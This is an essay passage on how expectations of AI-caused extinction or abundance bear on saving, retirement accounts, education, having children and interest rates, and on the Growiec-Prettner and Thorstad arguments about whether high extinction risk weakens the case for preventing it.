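In *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement*, the Bloomberg columnist Schrager (2026) considers three ways AI might affect the economy. AI might resemble railways and electricity, which transformed people's lives, but growth averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929. Growth at that pace wouldn't make up for how little Americans save. If AI is more powerful than that and cures cancer, people will live longer and need money for more years. They will also want human carers, whose wages will probably rise. If AI disappoints, the stock market may fall for years and governments will collect less tax, so people will need their savings more.

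Schrager's best point is about carers. Even if machines make most goods nearly free, an eighty-five-year-old may still have to pay someone to sit with them. This doesn't fully rebut Musk's view, since he expects robots to do that job too, and Schrager's reply that robot companions sound grim is a matter of taste. She agrees that extinction would remove the need to save, but calls it "certainly not a possibility that should dictate anyone's retirement strategy". The model supports her view if the risk is small, but her only argument against someone who believes it is 50% a decade is that the risk is far lower.

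Olivia Mitchell, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies pensions, called Musk's advice risky and potentially damaging, according to the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn’t a Retirement Strategy* (2026).

AI could also make savings more valuable than usual. If machines take the thirty-year-old's job at forty-five and nobody shares out the profits, she will need her savings for much longer than an ordinary retirement. If they have to last twice as long, each percentage point of probability she gives to losing her job counts double in the model. If she thinks extinction, abundance, a normal retirement and long unemployment are all equally likely, she should save 43% of her income. Under Denkenberger's rule, she would save 12.5%, although he makes an exception for people who expect AI to take their jobs soon.

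If she gave even odds to long unemployment, with extinction or abundance making up the rest, she should save 50%, the same as someone who expected nothing unusual to happen. So she needs some view about who will own transformative AI, as well as how likely it is.

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models an economy in which AI takes over people's work and each household's share of the new machine labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households then have a reason to build up wealth beforehand, even at poor returns, because it also gives them a larger share of that labour. In his baseline case, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without competition for machine labour. This result depends on the assumption that wealth decides who controls the machines, and it would be weaker if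 a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income.

The forum post *Rational retirement plans* argues that superintelligence will probably arrive within 20 years, and that money saved for later than that will be worth almost nothing whether superintelligence kills everyone or makes everyone rich. The post considers only these two extremes, and one reader replied with a case in between. AI might discover cures for ageing and most diseases, but the first clinics to offer them could treat only a limited number of patients and might favour the wealthy. In those first few years, having savings could keep a person alive.

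Another reader made a stranger argument for saving. He believes that every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, and that people can only experience the branches in which they survive. If he is right, someone deciding how much to save should plan as if she were certain to survive, even if AI kills everyone in 99 branches out of 100. But she also experiences the years before any catastrophe, and saving leaves her less to spend in those years in every branch.

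### Taking the money out early

In the model, she chooses once, at the start, and then waits. A real pension is less rigid, at least in the United States. Kaufman argues in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) that people who expect to end up either rich or dead often make a mistake by keeping all their savings outside retirement accounts. There is enough of a chance that they will want the money in old age, and they can withdraw it sooner in several ways.

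Americans usually owe an extra 10% on early withdrawals from retirement accounts, but U.S. Bank lists exceptions for disability, certain medical costs and some emergencies. People with a Roth account, which they fund with already-taxed income, can generally take out what they put in at any time without tax or penalty.

Many employers also add to what their staff save. Suppose the thirty-year-old pays in $100 and her employer adds $50. If she later withdraws the $150 early, she keeps $135 after the 10% charge, compared with $100 if she had never joined, both before income tax. So she should join even if she is sure she won't wait until sixty, provided her plan lets her keep and withdraw the employer's money. A reader of *Rational retirement plans* described turning down such an offer as taking a pay cut.

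Being able to withdraw early also reduces what she loses to extinction, but only if she sees it coming. Suppose the risk of extinction before retirement is 50%, but in half of those cases she would have a few years' warning and could spend the money first. She would then have a 75% chance of using her savings, and under the model she would save up to 43% instead of 33%. The true figure is lower because a few hurried years of spending are worth less than a retirement.

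Savings can serve moral aims too. Another reader of the same post pointed out that someone who expects AI soon might want enough money to leave her job and spend a few years working on making it safe, or to pay someone else to do so. A pension works for this if she can withdraw the money when she needs it. In Britain, the minimum age for drawing a private pension rises from 55 to 57 in 2028, so she would need to keep the money elsewhere if she is younger than that.

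### Education

Education is exposed to extinction risk in much the same way as a pension, because a student pays for it at the start and collects the benefit over the next forty years. But half a degree is usually worth much less than half of a full one to an employer, while half a pension keeps about half its value. A student who leaves after two years also can't get those years back, whereas a saver can withdraw money from a pension.

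Suppose an eighteen-year-old can start work now or study for three years first, and would stop working at 63 either way. Ignoring fees, the degree has to raise her pay by 7% to make up for the three years of lost wages if there is no extinction risk, by 9% if the risk is 10% a decade, and by 24% if it is 50% a decade. Plenty of degrees in medicine or engineering would raise her pay by more than 24%, but one that leads to slightly better office jobs might not.

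Automation is a bigger threat than extinction to the value of the student's degree. If she were certain to survive, but machines could do graduate jobs ten years after she finished, the degree would have to raise her pay by 30% during those ten years. That is a larger raise than she would need if she faced a 50% chance of extinction every decade. A student who worries about AI should therefore think harder about which skills will keep their value than about whether she will live to use them. Shorter courses help with both problems, since she can decide again at the end of each one. If she loves the subject, she also enjoys the three years of study as they happen.

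It is hard to test whether young people study less when they expect a shorter life, because people in poor health often come from poorer families. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) avoided this problem by studying Huntington disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. Oster and colleagues compared people who had inherited the mutation with people who had faced the same odds but had not. Those with the mutation completed less education and less job training. A 10% shorter life expectancy was associated with roughly 10% less college attendance.

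According to NBER's *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, a summary of related work by the same researchers, Huntington disease reduces life expectancy to about 60. An extinction risk of 10% a decade would have a similar effect on an eighteen-year-old who could otherwise expect to reach 78, reducing her life expectancy to about 62. If people responded to both dangers in the same way, a society that fully believed in this extinction risk would send about a fifth fewer of its young people to college.

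I would be a mistake to lean hard on that number.

In the 2012 version of the study, which looked at completing college instead of attending it, Oster and colleagues estimated a much weaker response, with only 4% fewer completions for a 10% shorter life. People with the mutation also know roughly when they will fall ill, whereas someone who fears extinction might die at 25 or live to 90. Early symptoms may also have made studying harder for a few people with the mutation.

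The summary also says that the researchers studied 1,001 people at risk who had chosen not to take the genetic test, although it is accurate and cheap. Many people would evidently rather not know, and some of those who never ask themselves how likely extinction is may be making the same choice.

### Having children

Much of the happiness a parent gets from a child comes early, so extinction risk reduces that expected happiness less than it reduces the expected value of a pension. At an extinction risk of 10% a decade, someone who has a baby now can expect to lose about 9% of the child's first eighteen years, while a pension payment due in thirty years loses 27% of its expected value. At 50% a decade, the losses are 43% and 87.5%. A person who mainly wants to raise a small child therefore has less reason to change her plans than one who mainly hopes for grandchildren.

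But the saving model counts only the saver's welfare. Having a child also affects the child, so the thirty-year-old has to ask whether it would be fair to bring her into a world that may end.

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise, a parent who writes about family life, says she thinks a reasonably happy life that ends early is better for the person who lives it than never being born. When a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether they could have a child despite the danger of nuclear war, he said yes, and Wise agrees with him. She thinks even 5, 10 or 20 more years would be very worthwhile for her own children. When she asked the older ones, they said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

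Wise's argument requires only that the child's life is good while it lasts, so that she has no complaint about having been born. It doesn't require that being born is better for her than not being born, which many philosophers would deny because if she hadn't been born, there would be no child to be worse off. She would still suffer a terrible loss if she died at nine, and her parents would have known it was possible. If the risk of extinction is 10% a decade, a baby born today has a 17% chance of dying in an extinction before she turns eighteen. That is well below the risk that parents accepted from ordinary disease for most of history, when something like half of all children died before growing up. If the risk is 50% a decade, the chance is 71%, which is worse than almost any parents have ever faced.

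Wise acknowledges that her argument assumes the worst case is death. A child could have reason to regret a long life under a cruel regime or in severe pain, a possibility Wise says she hasn't thought through and finds very hard to think about. On a person-affecting view this is the more important danger, because a child who suffered badly would be worse off than she should be, whereas nobody loses anything if the thirty-year-old stays childless. So a would-be parent should worry less about extinction than about existential catastrophes that people live through.

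A reader of Wise's post objected that no child consents to being born. This objection applies whatever the risk of extinction, so anyone who accepts it should already have been against having children.

Having children can take time from work on reducing extinction risk, which raises a separate moral question. Wise accepts that some people may decide it is acceptable to have a family anyway, and that others may care more about the work. She doubts that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers. She also thinks it would be corrosive for a field to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication. One compromise is to pay for expensive childcare so that parents have more time to work.

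It is harder to wait for more information before having a child than before saving for a pension. A thirty-year-old can put off a first child for two or three years to see how AI develops, but probably not for fifteen.

People who already have children face a milder version of the problem. Wise compares today's parents to those of 1750, who were teaching their children to be blacksmiths and shoemakers when the factories were coming. Stopping would still have been a mistake, because the factories took a long time to arrive. Her children go to school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home. She has also brought some of their pleasures forward, with more hugs and more travel, even when travel means missing school. The children lose little from these changes if they live to be ninety.

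### Saving under the nuclear threat

The threat of nuclear war gave millions of people a reason to doubt that they would reach retirement. People who worry about AI sometimes tell a story that the staff of RAND, the American think tank that planned for nuclear war, were so sure they would die before retirement that they turned down their pensions.

*Are you really in a race?* quotes the original passage from Daniel Ellsberg's memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*. Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, writes that he and Alain Enthoven did not join RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan because neither believed he had a chance of collecting on it. Both were in their late twenties, the youngest members of their department. The passage gives no sign that their older colleagues also stayed out of the plan. Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers* tells the story but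 mentions only Ellsberg.

Ellsberg lived to 92, and the danger he feared most turned out not to exist. American intelligence had predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but in 1961 it found four, while the United States had about forty. That doesn't make his choice foolish, because he could have judged his chances of survival correctly despite being wrong about the missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis a year later, President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

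Economists have looked for the same behaviour in whole populations. Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, compared private saving in the United States since the Second World War with the Doomsday Clock, on which the editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists show how close they think the world is to nuclear war. On all four of the measures he based on the clock, Americans saved significantly less when the threat was greater. The tests are not conclusive, as Slemrod acknowledged. The editors had moved the clock only about ten times by then, and inflation, taxes and state pensions were changing over the same years. Savers also may not have shared the editors' view of the threat.

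Slemrod next compared nineteen rich countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), using surveys from 1981–84. After controlling for other influences on saving, he found that the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 points higher.

This effect is too large to take at face value. If only those extra ten people in every hundred had saved less, each would have had to cut saving by 41% of income, and few people save that much. In the two-period model, even someone who goes from certain survival to a 50% chance cuts saving by only 17% of income. Perhaps fear had also spread among people who didn't call war likely. More probably, the fearful countries differed from the others in ways that Slemrod couldn't measure, and with only nineteen countries, a single unusual one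 can shift the result. The United States may have been such a country. According to a project description from the time in Grantome, a database of research grants, Americans had exceptionally high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest personal saving rates in the industrialised world.

In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) surveyed individual Americans by telephone in April and October 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving at all and planned to save less. This held after they controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

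It is the best of the three studies, but it still can't show that fear caused the lower saving. People who find it hard to save may adopt the fear as a reason not to, and the psychological questions may have missed some kinds of gloom. The timing was also unusual. The Cold War was ending, and between the two rounds of interviews Iraq invaded Kuwait and the United States entered a recession. Fear had been much more common a few years earlier. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%, compared with 29% in 1989.

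A more recent survey, reported in *YOLO* (Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, 2019), found that young people underestimate their own chances of survival and old people overestimate theirs. In a standard model of saving, these beliefs led the young to save 26% less than they would have with accurate beliefs. That is a bigger cut than the two-period model gives for an extinction risk of 10% a decade, although the two models are too different for an exact comparison.

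In a working paper based on a survey of nearly 5,000 Americans, Heimer and colleagues report that people who were too pessimistic about their survival were less likely to save, even after allowing for income and education. The relationship was at least as strong as the one between saving and financial literacy. Young people gave too much weight to rare and vivid causes of death such as plane crashes. Showing half of the respondents the correct survival figures for their age made little difference to their answers.

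This should make the thirty-year-old a little suspicious of her own estimates. Extinction is a vivid cause of death, so she may overestimate its likelihood. Even if her estimate for AI is right, she may save too little if she already underestimates her chance of reaching sixty for the usual reasons and then lowers it further to account for AI.

### What interest rates show

If enough people expected AI to kill them or make them rich, they would save less and borrow more, and lenders could charge higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this in a forum post to ask what investors believe. In the standard theory, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is roughly

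r = ρ + h + γg

where ρ is pure time preference, h is the yearly hazard, γ is the curvature of utility and g is the growth rate of consumption. With no pure time preference, no hazard, a γ of 1 and growth of 2% a year, the rate is 2%. An extinction risk of 50% a decade would raise it to almost 9%. Growth of 10% a year without any extinction risk would raise it to 10%.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) formally develops the argument that, because real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low at the time, either transformative AI was unlikely for several decades or financial markets were badly wrong. The argument doesn't separate hope of rapid growth from fear of extinction, since both push rates up.

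Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The objection matters most if AI brings new things to buy. Someone who expects only to have more of what she already owns has little reason to save, but she has a strong reason if she expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2040. The households in Maresca's model save for a similar purpose, and interest rates still rise, so a high rate wouldn't prove that people had stopped saving.

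In the latest version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, from July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examine how yields on US government bonds moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If the releases made investors expect either faster growth or extinction, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their dates for general AI.

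Taken literally, the standard theory implies that an average release made investors lower their estimate of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 points. The second explanation is hard to believe. If all thirty falls had lasted, investors would have lowered their estimate of that yearly chance by almost three percentage points in total, so they must have started with an estimate of more than a quarter per decade. It would also be odd for them to think extreme outcomes less likely each time AI progressed faster than expected.

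Andrews and Farboodi also describe explanations that do not involve extinction. AI may enrich people who already save a lot and want safe investments. Workers who hold safe bonds may expect AI to lower their incomes, even as the economy grows. Or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

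*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around the release of models that companies keep to themselves but rose around the release of those that anyone can download. Fear of extinction alone would not obviously produce that pattern, but expectations about who will profit from AI might. Who profits would also determine whether the thirty-year-old's savings would be worthless or unusually valuable if AI arrives and she survives.

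## Whether a high risk of extinction weakens the case for preventing it

Preventing extinction is an investment, like a pension, because people pay for it now and most of the benefit comes later. So although a high risk is the usual reason for wanting prevention, it might also be a reason to spend less on it. An economic argument about impatience and a philosophical argument about the length of the future both support this idea, and both depend on how long the danger lasts.

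### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, distinguish two risks of death. Each year, a person has a chance m of dying individually, for example from an illness or accident, and humanity has a chance M of going extinct. They assume that both chances are constant and that nobody has any pure time preference.

A selfish person cares only about whether she will be alive to enjoy a benefit, not about whether everyone else dies with her. She survives a year with probability (1 − M)(1 − m), so this is her discount factor, the weight she gives to a benefit one year away.

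If someone cares equally about every generation of her family, and births replace deaths so that the family line stays the same size, her discount factor is instead 1 − M. After she dies, a descendant will be there to enjoy the benefit unless humanity goes extinct.

| Weight on a benefit 30 years away | m and M both 1% | m rises to 5% | M rises to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
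| Family line of constant size | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

If a family grows by 1% a year and cares about its total wellbeing, its growth almost exactly offsets a 1% annual extinction risk. The discount is steady only if the family doesn't know when extinction will come. A family that knew humanity would die out in 2100 would give full weight to everything before then and none to anything after.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the danger, the weaker the incentive to prevent it. But they infer this from the higher discount rate, and their model doesn't include the option of investing in prevention to lower M.

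If a family line faces a steady annual risk M of dying out, it can expect to last 1/M years, which is 100 years if M is 1% and 20 years if M is 5%. A measure that removes a tenth of this year's risk lowers it by 0.1 percentage points in the first case and by 0.5 points in the second. Multiplying each reduction by the expected years gives 0.1 years in both cases. The higher risk shortens the expected future but makes the reduction proportionally larger, so the measure is worth the same.

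The paradox does appear when prevention is slow. If the measure removes a tenth of the risk in thirty years' time, it is worth 0.074 years when M is 1% but only 0.021 years when M is 5%, because humanity is less likely to survive long enough to benefit. So people who expect a high and steady risk should prefer measures that work soon.

Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for measures that people believe will work. Someone who expected a pause in dangerous AI development to reduce the underlying risk could support the pause, lower her estimate of M and become more patient. In the arithmetic above, permanently cutting the risk from 5% to 1% a year would add 80 years to the family's expected future. They call this the only exception, but it is a very large one, since hardly anyone would support prevention they thought was useless.

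In the surveys, people who feared nuclear war saved less, which is consistent with the claim that fear of extinction makes people impatient. But the surveys did not measure whether these people were less willing to pay for arms control.

### Thorstad's model

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, reaches a similar result for humanity as a whole. He starts from a simple model by Ord in which each century of human life has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives to the end of that century.

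Call the expected value of the whole future V. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. It then has this century's v, and faces a future just like the one it faced before. So

V = (1 − r)(v + V)

which gives

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of survival rises by fr. Survival is worth v + V, which equals v/r, so the gain is

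fr × v/r = fv

Suppose a century has value v = 1, the risk of extinction is r = 20% per century, and we remove a fraction f = 10% of this century's risk. That risk falls from 20% to 18%, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries, or ten years. The size of the risk makes no difference to the gain. If the risk were 2% per century, survival would be worth fifty centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would still be worth 0.1 centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only one century.

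This is a serious problem for strong longtermism. Cutting extinction risk from 10% to 9.9999% seemed to be worth 100 million lives, but it would be worth only 100,000 if a 10% risk returned every century.

Thorstad thinks that reducing existential risk is more important if humanity is otherwise likely to last. This is the optimism meant in the headline of Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), which could be misread as saying that a cheerful outlook makes people safer. Thorstad also accepts that some measures may be worth paying for because they benefit people alive today, and his argument does little to challenge those measures.

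### If the danger passes

Suppose instead that the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 centuries instead of five, so the same cut from 20% to 18% is worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 centuries. That is 200 times as much as if the risk stayed at 20% in every century.

| Risk this century | Cut by a tenth, risk stays | Cut by a tenth, risk falls to 0.1% | Cut by one point, risk stays | Cut by one point, risk falls to 0.1% |
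|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 20 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 50 | 0.02 | 10 |

The numbers in the table are centuries gained. A higher risk weakens the case for prevention only when the danger is permanent and people can reduce the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. If the danger is temporary and people can reduce the risk by a fixed share, a higher risk makes the case much stronger. The right column for AI depends partly on whether a bigger danger is easier to reduce. It may be easier if the first safety measures are cheap and nobody has taken them.

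The family in *The Paradox of Doom* is also more patient if the danger is temporary. If the extinction risk is 5% a year for ten years and then disappears, the family gives a benefit thirty years away a weight of 0.60, compared with 0.21 if the risk continues. It also gives a weight of 0.60 to a benefit sixty years away.

The dangerous period also has to be short. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 16 centuries. The same cut is worth about 8 centuries if the danger lasts five centuries, 3 if it lasts ten, and 0.4 if it lasts twenty. The later risk has to be very low too. If it fell only to 1% per century after two centuries, the cut would be worth 1.6 centuries.

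People who expect the worst danger from AI within a few decades already think the dangerous period is short. They still need a reason to expect such a large fall in risk afterwards. *How bad would human extinction be?*, a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, points out that a century is also too long a unit for studying such a danger. It extends the model to other paths of risk and to measures whose effects fade. Delay, for example, is much less useful than prevention. If a treaty postponed the entire 20% risk by ten years without reducing it, humanity would gain ten years in the one case in five where it later died out, or two years on average.

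Thorstad also considers a model in which the value of each century grows with the square of time. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 centuries like ours, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000. In the discussion of his forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), one participant objected that space settlement could make later centuries enormously more valuable in much less time. If every century after this one were worth a thousand of ours, cutting the risk from 20% to 18% would be worth about 80 centuries like ours, even if the danger never ended. Prevention could therefore be extremely valuable without a time of perils, though it would still be less valuable if the permanent risk were high than if it were low.

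A measure such as a lasting treaty might also lower the risk in every century. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth only 0.56 centuries, while cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 and cutting it by 99.5% is worth 995. But a 99.5% cut would bring the risk down to 0.1% per century, which would itself end the time of perils.

### Reasons to expect safety, and Thorstad's doubts

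The astronomer Carl Sagan, who gave the time of perils its name, thought humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise. Ord hopes humanity will mature, becoming more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that neither explains how growing wiser or more mature would reduce risk so much. A few countries each have at least 5% of the world's people. If such a country began to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, extinction would matter at most twenty times as much to it, but a fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% is 200-fold.

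That comparison is suggestive, but twenty times as much concern could produce more or less than twenty times as much safety. If a single treaty with good inspections would prevent most engineered pandemics, a moderate increase in concern could persuade governments to sign it. But Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that such a treaty would work, let alone last for thousands of years.

In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic reason why existential risk might eventually fall. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe. In his growth model, a society that uses its resources in the best way therefore moves more and more workers and scientists into safety. Existential risk may rise for a while, but under a range of assumptions it then falls exponentially towards zero.

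Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when most people who fear extinction worry about new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. And real governments don't spend in the best way, because each country bears the cost of its own safety work while the whole world benefits. I find this last objection the most damaging, since the argument depends on a level of cooperation that governments have rarely managed.

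Other people hope that settling space will reduce the risk. An asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, so settling Mars would protect humanity from most natural disasters. But Ord estimates that all natural existential risk over the next century is 1 in 10,000, while total existential risk is 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists would stop a superintelligent machine able to take over the Earth. A participant in the forum discussion answered that a Mars colony would have airlocks, constant monitoring and advance warning of any plague killing people on Earth. Thorstad agreed that Covid-19 might never have reached Mars, but thought that someone who could secretly infect everyone on Earth with a dormant virus might infect the colonists too.

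Shulman gave a longer list of reasons in a comment on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to protect people from biological attacks, and local production to help economies recover from disruption. Safe AI systems could block dangerous ones and enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He thinks humanity has a better-than-even chance of reaching such a stable state if it survives the next few centuries.

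### Whether surviving AI would end the danger

Thorstad leaves AI out of his article, explaining in a footnote that it raises too many questions to settle there. This is a big omission, because many of the people who give the highest estimates of risk worry mainly about AI.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that AI may be a transition risk, which people face once when they move from one situation to another. If humanity builds superintelligent AI and survives, that danger may be over, whereas the risk of nuclear war recurs every year that countries have the weapons. The reply adds that superintelligence may turn out to be impossible, in which case it poses no risk. After the progress of the last two years, I would give that possibility much less weight than the chance of surviving the transition.

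Surviving one transition wouldn't guarantee safety in the next. Companies could build a well-behaved system in 2030 and a more powerful, dangerous one in 2040. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023) warns that safe AI might still advance other dangerous technologies, such as bioengineering, faster than people could learn to control them. The argument for lasting safety is strongest if the first safe system can help stop dangerous ones, because each later transition would then be less dangerous.

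The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell suggests in *X-risk agnosticism* that a superintelligent system might watch the whole world and deal with threats before they grew. According to Chappell, Thorstad called the idea that superintelligence might greatly improve safety "gag-inducingly counterintuitive". Chappell thinks this shows a failure of imagination. He accepts that a world under constant surveillance would need strong protections for people's freedom. Without them, humanity could avoid extinction but end up under permanent tyranny.

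History is a poor guide to whether extinction risk will fall, because people have never had technology this powerful before. One participant in the forum discussion argued that the risk must have been low for most of the past, because we are still here. If it is high now, they said, a return to a low level would be no stranger than its staying high forever. Another replied that if sudden changes in risk are rare, the present level may well persist.

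### How likely a time of perils has to be

Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis probably false in his 2022 working paper, and the published version calls the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell answers that a small probability may be enough. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 1% chance that a 20% risk this century will be followed by 0.1% per century, and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth

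0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.3

centuries on average. That is three times the value it would have if the danger were certain to stay, and two-thirds of it comes from the possibility she thinks very unlikely. In the example of a cut from 10% to 9.9999%, a 1% chance of a million-year future would make the cut worth about 1.1 million lives, compared with 100,000 if a 10% risk were certain to return every century.

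Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that people can't simply assume a probability of 1%. The strongest versions of the time of perils hypothesis combine four claims:

- Existential risk this century is very high, perhaps 10% to 20%.
- It will fall quickly within a few centuries.
- The risk per century will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.
- It will stay low, without exception, for a million years or more.

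He says such a combination deserves a tiny probability unless somebody gives good arguments for it. For comparison, he says he could easily give a probability below 10^−100 to a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols for ever. Chappell answers that the carol future is far less credible than a time of perils. I agree, because people want to survive and will work to lower the risk, while nobody is trying to bring about the carol future.

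Anyone who thinks the present risk is high already accepts one of the four claims. The other three also support one another, since whatever made humanity 10,000 times safer might well be hard to undo. Humanity could also last for thousands of centuries without perfect safety. If a 20% risk returned in one century out of every thousand, it would add only 0.02 percentage points to the average risk per century. These points make a probability far below 1% hard to defend, but they don't show that the probability is high.

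Rethink Priorities divides the AI version of the argument into 18 premises about present dangers, what safe AI could do, how good the future would be, and what morality requires. It considers a low probability that all 18 are true reasonable, possibly under 1%. If the premises were independent, that probability would be 1.8% if each had an 80% chance of being true, and 15% if each had a 90% chance. But they aren't independent, and Rethink Priorities says some may not be necessary. Several concern the value of the future, so the chance that extinction risk falls is higher than the chance that all 18 are true.

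Thorstad has a stronger argument when he warns against relying repeatedly on small probabilities. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, AI safety does about 4,000 times as much good as bednets. If their argument works only if we live in a time of perils, and there is a 1% chance that we do, the advantage falls to 40 times. If it also needs a moral view that has a 1% chance of being right, and the two are independent, bednets do more good.

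People can also underestimate the chance of a long future if they ignore their uncertainty about the risk. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true figure is at least ten times lower. Someone who found 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should give humanity an 18% chance of lasting that long, with nearly all of that chance coming from the lower estimate. Shulman uses a similar point, from the climate economist Martin Weitzman, to argue against discounting the distant future at one fixed rate.

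This makes a long future more likely without necessarily making prevention more valuable. Suppose someone thinks the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. In both cases, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 0.1 centuries to the expected future, so the average gain is also 0.1 centuries. If she multiplies the average reduction in risk by the average length of the future, she gets about 5 centuries, which is fifty times too much. As a participant in the forum discussion noticed, this combines the large risk reduction in the dangerous world with the long future of the safe one. Prevention has very high value only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

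### A danger in one person's life

Thorstad compares two dangers that an individual might face. In one, you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and will probably have a long and happy life if you survive. In the other, the 20% daily risk lasts all year. Removing Saturday's risk would raise your chance of surviving the weekend from 64% to 80%. If the danger lasts all year, removing today's risk would give you about one extra day on average, and you would still have almost no chance of surviving the year. Thorstad thinks it would then make more sense to use your resources to enjoy the time you have.

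The thirty-year-old's pension shows the same difference. Suppose there is a 50% risk of extinction over the next decade and none afterwards. Ignoring other causes of death, her chance of reaching sixty would rise from 50% to 100% if governments removed that risk. If the 50% risk returned every decade, removing only the first decade's risk would raise her chance from 12.5% to 25%. Her pension therefore gives her a strong reason to want the first decade's risk removed if the danger is temporary, and a weaker reason if it recurs.

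The next table shows how many years of life she would gain on average from removing all of the coming decade's risk, if nothing except extinction could kill her before eighty.

| Risk in the coming decade | If the danger then ends | If the same risk returns every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 4 years |
| 50% | 23 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 42 years | 10 years |

If the danger stays, she can't gain more than the ten years she has made safe, just as humanity can't gain more than one century in Thorstad's model. But she has only fifty years to lose, so at a 10% risk she gains nearly as much from a safer decade even if Thorstad is right that the danger won't pass.
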